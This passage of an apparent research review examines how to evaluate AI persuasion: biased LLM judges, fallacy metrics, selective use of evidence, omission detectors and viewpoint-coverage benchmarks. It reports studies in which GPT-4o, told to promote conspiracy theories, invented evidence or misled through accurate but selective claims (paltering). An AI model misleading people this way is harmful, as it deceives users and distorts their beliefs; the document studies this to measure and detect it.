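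Judges may reward good writing instead of good reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges graded answers to questions about images. Adding an ordinary plausible explanation to an answer shifted their verdicts about as much as adding text designed to persuade them. This is a particular problem for persuasion research because the models being tested are very good at sounding plausible.

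A claim of expertise can also sway a judge that has seen the evidence itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that checked whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also read a false verdict from a supposed expert scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99. Trusting a supposed expert over the evidence is the kind of fallacy that an evaluator might want a judge to detect.

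Stronger judges are less easily swayed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts but only 12% to 15% for the strongest family of models. Having several judges vote helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. Judges may also share mistakes with people. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models and found that a somewhat larger share of stronger models' logical errors were ones that a theory of human reasoning predicts (a correlation of about 0.4). A judge that makes these errors might approve the same arguments that fool listeners.

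How evaluators count fallacies also affects how models compare. *DeflectBench* (2026) checks replies for three types of fallacy and divides the number of types present by the reply's length. This favors longer replies. Claude Opus 4.7's replies averaged 493 tokens (words or parts of words) and Grok 4.3's averaged 65, so one fallacy in a reply of average length would give Claude a density of 0.2 per 100 tokens and Grok 1.5. The share of replies with any fallacy has the opposite bias, since longer replies have more room for mistakes. It seems best to report both measures.

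### Swapping the conclusion

A judge might also approve bad arguments because it agrees with their conclusions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this as a known bias called "fallacy oversight", which means overlooking errors in the reasoning when the final answer is correct.

The evidence is mixed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an LLM judge rated arguments as clearer and better supported when they contradicted the debating models' prior beliefs. But the judge may not have shared those beliefs, or the models may have written better arguments against them.

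A more direct test is to change the conclusion and keep the argument's form. For example, a 2026 competition run by SemEval, a series of language-technology contests, included this argument: not all canines are fish, and no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, which makes the argument easy to accept. If "mammal" is replaced with "bird", the premises are still true but the conclusion, that every canine is a bird, is false, so the form must be faulty in both versions.

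The contest used many such arguments, called syllogisms, some valid and some not, with believable and unbelievable content. The content effect measures how much believability influences a judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge gets these shares of verdicts right:

| Form | Believable | Unbelievable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98% | 90% | 8 points |
| Faulty | 70% | 94% | 24 points |

**Content effect = (8 + 24) ÷ 2 = 16 points**

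A judge that looked only at an argument's form would score zero. The judge in the table accepts 30% of faulty arguments when they seem believable and 6% when they don't.

Researchers have largely solved the problem for syllogisms by not leaving the verdict to the language model. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a model to help translate each argument into symbols, then looked up the result in a table of the 24 valid forms. Their system scored perfectly on the basic English task. Diallo (2026) had five language-model classifiers vote and used a logic program when they disagreed, which gave 94.3% accuracy and a small content effect.

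No such table exists for the cameras argument, because its missing premise is a claim about towns rather than a matter of logical form. Evaluators can still swap the conclusion, but they need to choose the pair carefully. A judge might accept the argument that crime fell after cameras were installed, so cameras cut crime, yet reject the argument that crime rose after they were installed, so cameras increased it. This could be bias, but it could also be reasonable, since cameras have an obvious way of deterring burglars and no obvious way of encouraging them.

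A fairer pair of arguments would take opposite sides of a contested policy. One could argue that rent control works because rents in an invented city rose more slowly after it was introduced, and the other that abolishing rent control works because rents rose more slowly after it was abolished. The figures and wording should match, and people from both political sides should first confirm that the arguments are equally strong. If the judge gives one side an average grade of 62 across such pairs and the other 48, it favours the first side by 14 points.

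Adding a clumsily written version of each argument to the test would measure the effect of fluency. It would also show whether good writing helps a faulty argument most when the judge already favors its conclusion. A judge with a 14-point tilt could still be useful for comparing the reasoning of two chatbots on the same side, but not of chatbots on opposite sides.

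## Detecting selective use of evidence

An argument can also mislead by leaving out evidence, even when its claims are true and its reasoning is sound. In the bypass example, one chatbot left out the injuries on the bypass itself, which made a 22.5% fall in injuries look like a 45% fall.

Selective use of evidence means presenting facts that favour a conclusion and leaving out relevant facts that count against it. It is one form of paltering, which means creating a false impression with true statements. Another is saying that a minister met a company in May and that the company won a contract in June, and letting listeners assume a connection.

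Most fact-checking of AI persuaders assesses each claim separately, so it can't detect a missing fact. In the *Levers* experiments, for example, the models would have received the same accuracy scores whatever facts they had left out.

### Ten studies with mixed results

Suppose ten independent studies have tested whether free school breakfasts improve pupils' grades. Five found that they do and five found that they don't. Each study has a likelihood ratio of 2, so a favourable result is twice as likely if breakfasts work as if they don't, and an unfavourable result is half as likely.

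Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, each favourable study doubles the odds and each unfavourable one halves them. A chatbot accurately describes the five favourable studies but doesn't mention the unfavourable ones.

**Odds = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1**

**Belief = 32 ÷ 33 = 97%**

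The chatbot described only the five studies that each doubled the odds, which moved the listener from 50% to 97%. If it had also described the five that each halved the odds, the listener would have stayed at 50%. The chatbot added those 47 points without making a false claim. Its reasoning was also valid, since five such studies would justify 97% if there were no others.

However, leaving out the unfavourable studies might not sway a listener who knows that ten studies exist and that the chatbot has shown every favourable one. This listener can infer that the other five were unfavourable, and should stay at 50%.

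A listener between these cases knows that the chatbot shows every favourable study and no others, but thinks there are equally likely to be five studies or ten. Five favourable results out of five would be strong evidence, while five out of ten would be no evidence. Bayes' rule gives a belief of about 66%. That is too high if there are ten studies and much too low if there are only five, so a listener's suspicion can also make an honest summary less convincing than it should be.

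### What listeners can infer from silence

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made the classic argument that buyers should assume that anything a seller keeps quiet about is unfavourable. Suppose that every restaurant has a hygiene grade from A to D and can choose whether to display it:

1. If customers assumed that a restaurant with no card was average, the A restaurants would display theirs to show that they were better.
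2. Customers would then know that a restaurant with no card had a B at best, so the B restaurants would gain by displaying theirs.
3. The C restaurants would then do the same, to avoid looking like a D.
4. Only the D restaurants would have no reason to display a card, so customers would treat a missing card as a D.

Economists call this unravelling. If it always happened, a persuader who couldn't lie would gain nothing by withholding evidence. But it depends on conditions that conversations with chatbots often don't meet.

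A restaurant may display a poor hygiene grade because customers know it has one and would assume that a hidden grade was even worse. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a common finding in earlier models that this process, called unravelling, fails when listeners are unsure how much evidence a persuader has and the persuader can't prove that there is no more. Few people know how many studies there are on school breakfasts, for example, so they can't tell whether a persuader has left some out. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) analyses a persuader with this problem, who can prove the result of each experiment but not that he has disclosed them all.

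Unravelling can also fail when the listener has only a few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) gives the example of a buyer who can buy a product, buy it with an add-on, or buy nothing. If the buyer would make the same choice for a good product and a slightly better one, the seller of the better one has no reason to prove the difference. Voters choosing between two candidates are in a similar position.

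### Whether people allow for selection

Most persuaders have more evidence than they can present, so they must choose what to show. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students in New York on how people respond to this selection.

In each round, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both contained balls lettered A to D, but As made up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow one. A sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and chose which of those balls to show a receiver, who then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. Senders couldn't lie about the balls, and everyone knew how many balls the sender could choose from.

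When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the probability of red at 82% on average, which is correct for a ball drawn at random. When the sender had chosen the A from 50 balls, they put it at 64%. They were right to lower their estimate but should have lowered it further. Fifty draws from the yellow urn would produce at least one A 99.5% of the time, so an A from a sender who always showed the best ball would be almost no evidence for red.

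Not every sender did that. In three of the six conditions, between 9% and 18% of senders tended not to show high letters when the urn was yellow, even though this cost them money. An A therefore gave receivers some information. Even after accounting for this, their estimates were about 10 points too high on average when the sender chose one ball from 50. People talking to a chatbot would probably find it harder to allow for selection, because nobody tells them how much evidence it had to choose from.

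The amount of evidence a persuader presents is a poor guide to how selectively the persuader chose it. Senders who had only as many balls as they were allowed to show often hid bad ones, and showed only about two-thirds of the number allowed. Senders with 10 or 50 balls showed 95% to 100% of the number allowed, because they had enough good ones to fill their message.

Requiring more evidence helped only when there was less to choose from. With 10 balls available, raising the limit from one ball to three increased the correlation between the urn's real colour and the receivers' estimates from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 available, the same change made no clear difference (0.23 with one ball and 0.15 with three). A chatbot that cites three studies instead of one may therefore be more informative on a question with ten studies, but not on one with hundreds.

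### Choosing what to investigate

A persuader can steer even a perfectly rational listener without hiding anything, by choosing what to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and can choose which tests to run and which questions to ask witnesses, but must report the results in full.

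With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
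| Clearing | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants although she knows that only 30 are guilty, and each of her decisions is reasonable given what she has learned. The prosecutor can arrange the evidence so that more cases just reach the threshold for conviction, but he can't make her more suspicious on average. Her average belief in a defendant's guilt is still 30%, because she thinks 60 of them are each 50% likely to be guilty and the other 40 are certainly innocent.

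Evaluators can use this limit as a benchmark. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide which side an AI argues on each of many factual questions. If listeners started with beliefs that were right on average, and fully allowed for how the AI chose its evidence, they would move away from the AI's side as much as towards it. In the persuasion experiments, people mostly moved towards the assigned side. This suggests they didn't fully allow for how the AI chose its evidence, although on policy questions they may also have been responding to arguments about values.

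A chatbot with web search could select evidence by searching only for "benefits of school breakfasts" and faithfully reporting what comes up. Comparing its answer with its search results would reveal no omissions, so evaluators also need a record of what it searched for.

### An AI restricted to accurate claims

Study 3 of the conspiracy experiments shows how far an AI can mislead people while making mostly accurate claims. Costello and colleagues repeated Study 2 with 818 new participants, but told GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. In Study 2, they had allowed it to invent evidence.

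| | Allowed to invent evidence (Study 2) | Told to be accurate (Study 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average claim accuracy when promoting | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Claims rated false when promoting | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Rise in belief after promotion | 11.9 | 4.55 |
| Fall in belief after debunking | 12.9 | 10.98 |

The accuracy figures are average ratings out of 100 from an AI fact-checker, not the share of claims that were true. The instruction hardly affected debunking, but it reduced the effect of promotion to 4.55 points (95% interval 2.51 to 6.58), about a third of its size in the first two studies.

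Part of this drop occurred because the model didn't follow its instruction to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the promotion conversations. Often it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its Study 2 effect, or between 7 and 8 points. The requirement to be accurate therefore limited a compliant model less than the 4.55 suggests.

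Costello and colleagues explain the remaining effect by distinguishing the truth of each claim (local truth) from the truth of the overall conclusion (global truth). Since most of the theories were false, the model was mostly using accurate claims to support false conclusions. The researchers suggest it did this by paltering, for example by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

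That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because nobody measured what the model left out. Some of the model's claims were still false, and others may have been only partly accurate. But belief rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of these conversations rated most accurate, so the remaining falsehoods are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

The comparison with Study 2 is also less reliable than one within a single experiment, because Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups separately and participants in Study 3 were about eleven years younger on average. But if younger people were harder to persuade in general, debunking should have become much weaker too.

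### Why the text alone is not enough

A detector that reads only a chatbot's answer cannot always tell whether the chatbot left out evidence. In the breakfast example, an honest chatbot might describe five favourable studies because no others exist, while a selective chatbot might write exactly the same paragraph by leaving out five unfavourable ones. The detector has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong about one of them.

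The models tested in *RCMN* (2026) saw only a message and some context, so, like the fallacy detectors that struggled with cherry picking, they had little outside evidence. They could often infer how readers would interpret the message and what its writer wanted to achieve, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on missing information.

A detector can still make an informed guess if it has some information about the subject. If its training data covered all ten studies, it may detect that five are missing, but it is then using evidence from outside the text.

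### Measuring the belief gap

The most direct test compares a message with a known body of evidence:

1. Before testing the persuader, collect the relevant evidence on the question, with suggestions from people on both sides.
2. Estimate how strongly each item supports or counts against the conclusion.
3. Mark the items that the persuader mentioned.
4. Work out what a listener should believe if those were the only items, and what a listener should believe given all of them.
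5. Subtract one from the other.

**Belief gap = 97 − 50 = 47 points**

Few real studies have an agreed likelihood ratio. Evaluators can instead randomly assign people to read either the persuader's message or the full evidence, and compare what they believe afterwards. This takes longer, and people may not read the full evidence carefully if it is long.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, made a similar comparison for news previews, using language models in place of readers. These previews are the headlines and pictures that people see on social media and often share without opening the article. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on people breaking the law, while the full article emphasises public concern that the operations were too aggressive and affected ordinary immigrants.

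Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each described what someone would understand from an article's preview alone, then from the whole article. Each then judged whether the preview had left out something that substantially changed the meaning. The researchers kept only the previews on which the two models agreed, which left 6,000, half of them misleading. Three people checked the test set and mostly agreed with the labels.

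The researchers then tested whether smaller or openly available models could tell which previews were misleading, with the full article in front of them:

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Sound previews passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained for this task | 88% | 84% |

Without special training, the small model missed most of the misleading previews. Step-by-step reasoning helped it catch more but also led it to flag many more previews that were sound, apparently because it treated harmless differences as misleading. Training on examples that contrasted the two readings worked better.

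These figures probably overstate how well the models would do on real persuaders. Li and colleagues removed the previews that the labelling models disagreed on, which were probably the difficult ones. The models were also given an article containing the missing information, whereas an evaluator checking a chatbot usually has to find it.

### Searching for the missing facts

Early attempts to detect cherry-picking automatically had little success. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes a fact-checking system with an F1 score close to zero on claims in the category "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking", although fewer than 7% of its training examples belonged to that category. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) compared several articles about the same event to find important statements that each had left out, but its system could wrongly report an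 omission when an article made the same point in different words.

Newer systems try to identify what a particular text leaves out. *Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes a news item and finds three related articles from the previous seven days. A language model compares each sentence of the item with each article and briefly describes any fact the sentence lacks. Another program then uses these descriptions to decide whether the item is misinformation. In one example from the paper, an item describes a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. It omits two facts found in other reports: only two officers were on duty, and the protesters had tried to storm government buildings.

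The system had an average F1 score of 0.786 on English items and 0.887 on Chinese ones. Without the related articles, its scores were about 0.04 lower. These scores measure how well the system separates real news from misinformation, including misinformation with made-up claims, but not how often it found the right missing fact.

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that also compares a news item with related coverage, but tries to infer why the writer left something out. The researchers had a language model sort the omissions it found in 1,000 items into eight types. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and other people's viewpoints, while real news more often simplified complicated issues. This suggests that evaluators could treat some kinds of omission as more suspicious than others.

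Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the related articles with a language model's guesses about what was missing. On English items, the F1 score was 0.711 for a basic detector that read only the item, 0.734 to 0.742 with the guesses, and 0.753 with real articles, so the guesses provided more than half of the real articles' benefit. This qualifies the rule that text alone can't reveal an omission, since a model with enough general knowledge can often identify what kind of fact is likely to be missing. Its guesses would still be less reliable for recent events or obscure studies absent from its training data.

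### Selection, chance and ignorance

A missing fact doesn't prove that the persuader chose to leave it out. Suppose a chatbot has room for two of the ten breakfast studies, five of which are favourable, and picks them at random. Both will be favourable 2 times in 9, so a single one-sided answer is weak evidence of bias. If three chatbots each picked at random, the probability that all their answers would favour breakfasts is about 1 in 91.

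Farina and colleagues point out that proving selection requires either evidence of the persuader's intent or a pattern over repeated observations. Collecting enough observations of a newspaper can take years, whereas an evaluator can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times in an afternoon. But the chatbot's answers may all reflect one tendency, such as citing the most famous studies, so a consistent pattern shows that it selects evidence without showing why.

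Evaluators can ask the same chatbot to argue the opposite case in a new conversation, which helps distinguish selective omission from ignorance. If it cites the five unfavourable studies, it could have mentioned them earlier. If it still can't find them, the problem is more likely ignorance, and the remedy would be better search or training.

Even a detailed record of how a chatbot produced an answer may not show whether it used evidence selectively. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations of automated decisions, such as telling a rejected applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan. A decision usually has many true explanations of this kind, and a bank could choose the one that makes it look best. The paper finds that such choices can look like ordinary variation, and recommends setting rules in advance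 for how to choose explanations. For the same reason, evaluators should decide what a fair answer has to include before they see the chatbot's answer.

### Which omissions matter

Every summary leaves something out, so a detector that flagged every omission would flag every answer. Farina and colleagues quote the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote in 1922 that newspapers constantly choose what to print and how prominently, and that "There are no objective standards here." That may be true of a front page, which doesn't address one specific question, but when a chatbot answers such a question, an evaluator can at least ask whether the missing facts would have changed the answer.

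To test this, an evaluator can put all the omitted evidence back at once and see how much the supported belief changes. Testing omissions one at a time can make each look minor. Adding one unfavourable breakfast study to the five favourable ones lowers the belief only from 97% to 94%, but adding all five lowers it by 47 points. When evidence is hard to quantify, evaluators could borrow the standard from *What's Left Unsaid?*, which counts an omission as misleading if it changes what kind of event readers think happened, what they think caused it or how they feel about it.

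Another test is whether the chatbot would have included a fact if that fact had favoured the other side. An evaluator could invent ten studies, describe them to the chatbot and ask for a short summary. In a second version, the studies would have the same sizes and methods but opposite results. A chatbot that chooses studies for their quality should pick the same ones both times. If it mentions a large trial only when the result is favourable, it is choosing by the result.

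Lack of space often doesn't justify leaving out evidence. Li and colleagues had models rewrite misleading headlines using at most three extra words, and many headlines could be fixed within that limit. The breakfast chatbot could have added "five other studies found no benefit", six words that would have brought a careful listener back to 50%.

A summary can be fair without giving both sides equal space. If eight of the ten studies had been favourable and two unfavourable, the full evidence would support a belief of 98%. A summary that described two from each side would look balanced but leave the listener at 50%, which is about as misleading as describing only the five favourable studies in the original example. This standard applies to omitted facts, but omitted opinions need a different one because nobody can give them a likelihood ratio.

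People may disagree about how much each piece of evidence should count. Suppose a critic thinks the unfavourable breakfast studies were poorly run and deserve a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. All ten studies would then support a belief of 81%, and the gap would be 16 points instead of 47. An evaluator should report both gaps. If the gap stays large under every reasonable weighting, the summary is misleading. If it disappears under some of them, the chatbot's choice of studies may be defensible.

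## One-sided answers and the fair representation of viewpoints

Studies alone can't settle whether a city should make its buses free. Two residents could agree on every cost and passenger figure and still disagree, because one objects to paying for other people's journeys and the other thinks a city owes everyone a way to get around. An evaluator can still check how fairly an answer presents people's opinions, but can't work out what a listener should believe given all the evidence, as in a test for omitted facts.

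An answer to a contested question is one-sided if it treats one view better than others that deserve as much of a hearing. This can happen in four ways:

- **Stating an opinion.** The answer recommends free buses.
- **Leaving views out.** It never mentions the people who would rather keep fares and run more buses.
- **Presenting a view weakly.** It gives three reasons and a statistic in favour of free buses, and adds that "some people worry about the cost".
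- **Treating mirror-image requests differently.** The chatbot writes a rousing speech for free buses, but a request for a speech against them gets a lukewarm one full of caveats.

An evaluator should separately measure whether an answer recommends a view, leaves views out, or describes any of them unfairly, because an answer can have one of these faults without the others. For example, it might describe every view generously and then recommend one, or recommend nothing but leave out half the views.

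Most of the persuaders in the experiments so far were instructed to argue for one side. A low score for representing other views would show only that such a model followed its instructions. Evaluators therefore also have to test how fairly a model represents different views when a user asks a question and nobody has told the model to persuade.

### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) review 70 works on how models can reflect human disagreement in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They warn that an answer can contain many views and still represent nobody, if nobody holds those views. Evaluators therefore need two measures. Coverage is the share of the views people hold that an answer includes, and validity is the share of the views in the answer that people hold.

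Suppose a survey finds that a city's residents hold five views about bus fares:

| View | Residents | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Make buses free for everyone | 35% | Yes |
| Keep fares and run more buses | 30% | No |
| Make buses free for people on low incomes | 20% | Yes |
| Keep fares, because passengers should pay their own way | 10% | Yes |
| Charge more at rush hour and less at other times | 5% | No |

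The chatbot's answer contains three of these views, plus a fourth that no resident holds, which is that the city should abolish its buses.

**Coverage = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%**

**Validity = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%**

A poor answer can score well on either measure alone. A chatbot that listed forty opinions would probably reach 100% coverage, and one that mentioned only free buses would have 100% validity but 20% coverage. Evaluators can also weight each view by how many people hold it, which gives this answer a weighted coverage of 65% (35 + 20 + 10). None of these figures measures how well the answer presents a view, so a dismissive half-sentence could count as much as a full paragraph.

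### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Including every reasonable view in an answer is known as Overton pluralism, a term from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions acceptable in public debate at a given time.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a test called OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 Americans, who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other matters of value. Each participant answered three of the questions:

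1. The participant wrote down their own view in a sentence or two.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated how far each one represented that view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.
4. The researchers grouped together people who had voted alike, and treated each group as one viewpoint.
5. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4.

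On gun control, for example, the votes revealed six viewpoints. An answer that satisfied only the people who wanted stricter laws (61% of participants) and one group with a mixed position (5%) would have a coverage of 2 in 6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of 0.66.

The eight models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Coverage reached only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight answers satisfied its holders. Weighted coverage averaged 0.48, below the 0.52 a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. Only DeepSeek V3 scored above 0.52.

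These scores don't mean that models mention about 40% of the views people hold. An answer with a fair paragraph on each of six views might get a 3 from all six groups and score zero, while an answer that delighted one group and ignored the rest would score 0.17. People might also feel unrepresented, and give a low rating, when an answer states their view accurately but states the opposing view just as well. The ranking of the models was stable when Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried other thresholds, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measures.

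Repeating a study with 1,208 people for every new model would be expensive, so the researchers tested whether an LLM judge could predict the ratings. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each participant's written view and the same person's ratings of the other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from averaging the person's other ratings.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.88 between the judge's ranking of the models and the human one. But that figure comes from substituting the judge's scores for the human ratings of one model at a time, while keeping the human ratings for the other seven. Comparing all eight of the judge's published scores with the human ones gives a rank correlation of only about 0.26. The judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it second from last. The models' scores were close together, which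 makes any ranking unstable, but a developer who relied on this judge could easily pick the wrong model.

Coverage also depends on how the user asks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) describes a test that splits real online discussions into separate claims and measures how many an answer includes. Models covered fewer claims when the user had revealed their own belief. An evaluator should therefore ask each question at least twice, once neutrally and once after stating an opinion.

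Developers can train models for coverage, which makes validity more important. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded a small model for matching a list of reference views and for not repeating itself. The trained model's average coverage score was 46.7, compared with 27.2 for the same model before this training when it was explicitly instructed to give several perspectives. But the reward did not directly penalise distinct views that nobody holds.

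### Perceived slant and balanced approval

Another approach is to ask people whether an answer favours one political side. In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had Americans compare pairs of answers and judge whether they favoured Democrats or Republicans. An answer can do well on this test and still represent few people. For example, a vague, moderate reply may favour neither party and satisfy hardly anyone. Conversely, an answer that covers five of six viewpoints may look slanted because it omits the sixth.

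OpenAI's o4-mini was the second most slanted model in the 2025 ratings, but it had the best coverage in OvertonBench on 15 of the same questions. Across the seven models in both studies, those with better coverage tended to look more slanted (a correlation of about 0.4), though with so few models this could easily be chance. Meta reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, yet Llama 4 had lower coverage on both the political questions and the others.

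Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose defining a neutral answer by how much each of the two sides of an issue approves of it. The answer must meet two conditions. First, no other available answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. Second, among the answers that meet the first condition, it has the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

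They tested the definition on 20 American controversies, such as abortion and gun control, using 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts, some neutral and others strongly favouring one side. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote two one-sided versions, one arguing for each side, and a balanced version with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. The 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing where it came from.

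The table shows average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0 means strongly disagree, 0.5 is neutral and 1 means strongly agree.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced version | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
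| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's answers show why the definition needs both conditions. The gap between the sides was only 0.01, the same as for the balanced version, but both sides preferred the balanced version. The balanced version came closest to meeting the definition on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer came closest on more than three.

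The other four models' default answers got more approval from the liberal side on average, but on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of them got more approval from the conservative side. People's own views on labour unions and the death penalty also had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative overall. A single left–right score would hide these differences. Default answers to politically charged questions got less approval than answers to neutral ones, so a test that uses only neutral wording will probably overstate how much people approve of the models' answers.

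People approved of a balanced answer less than one that argued for their own side. The drop in approval was less than 10% on average, but 26% among opponents of legal abortion.

### Whether approval measures fairness or comfort

People generally like to hear that they are right, so high approval may show only that an answer was comfortable to read. The data give this objection some support. Participants rated an answer that argued only for their own side as at least as fair as the balanced one. Ratings of approval, bias, fairness and inclusion rose and fell together, which suggests they measured a single attitude. Stray and colleagues themselves call this attitude ideologically motivated approval.

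However, their definition works even if individual participants don't judge fairly. An answer that favors one side will usually annoy the other, which produces a gap in approval. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect, so approval from both sides is not easy to get. Stray and colleagues add that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of people who disagree. Participants who approved of an answer were also more likely to trust the model and want to use it again.

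This defence works for matters on which the two sides want different things, but not for things that both would rather not hear or that neither cares about. For example, supporters and opponents of free buses might equally approve of an answer that never mentions residents who can't use a bus. A related objection is that equal approval treats the powerful and the powerless alike. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. Both points are reasonable, but they apply only to groups that the evaluator has already counted as a side.

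Approval is also not evidence of truth. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future research. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, participants were barely more likely to sense dishonesty when more of their partner's claims were inaccurate. Committed opponents of a view might check the claims supporting it more carefully than those participants did, but they might also reject true claims.

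An experiment could help show whether participants approve of an answer because it is fair or because it is comfortable. The evaluator would add a relevant, accurate fact that is awkward for both sides, such as a forecast that the buses will lose money with or without fares, and show this version to a random half of the participants. If approval fell on both sides, the ratings would partly reflect comfort. Participants could also rate the answers again after hearing the other side's case in a structured discussion, as in a deliberative poll.

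### Which views deserve a place

One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin." People rarely disliked the balanced answers, but when they did, they were more likely to complain of both-sidesism than when they disliked other answers. The complaint is weak for vouchers, where much of the disagreement is about values, but much stronger for factual questions that the evidence has settled. Presenting such a question as still open is false balance, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns could result from a badly drawn Overton window.

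Stray and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Users' questions often combine the two. Whether schools should require the measles vaccine depends partly on how much one values parental choice, but the question may also involve the false belief that the vaccine causes autism. A fair answer presents the case for parental choice in terms its supporters would accept. If it mentions the belief about autism, it should say that the belief is false. An evaluator can include both views on the reference list, but should mark which views an answer has to present as defensible and which it may correct.

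**Fringe views** raise a different problem, because an answer that included every opinion would be too long to read. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for five views, any like-minded group of at least a fifth of the population is entitled to one. In the bus survey, this would guarantee a place for the three most popular views. Stray and colleagues would still make exceptions, such as for incitement to imminent violence.

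Because this rule weights views by how many people hold them, it could exclude a view that has good arguments behind it but few supporters. Only 5% of residents favour higher fares at rush hour, but suppose most transport economists do. An answer that left this view out would lose only 5 points of weighted coverage. The *Roadmap* defines a reasonable answer more broadly, including any view that many people agree with or that has suggestive evidence, even if that evidence is inconclusive. Evaluators could keep one list of popular views and another of views that specialists with different politics consider serious, and report coverage of each, though someone would still have to choose the specialists.

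**The choice of population** matters just as much. Suppose the survey had also included people from nearby villages, who hold two further views: that the city should run buses to the villages, and that it should abolish its buses. The same answer now includes four of seven views, so its coverage falls from 60% to 57%, while its validity rises from 75% to 100%. Both sets of scores are correct, but they apply to different populations. OvertonBench drew its viewpoints from people in the United States, and Wu and Bodhwani found no study that measured this kind of pluralism separately for particular countries or social groups.

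### Mirror-image requests

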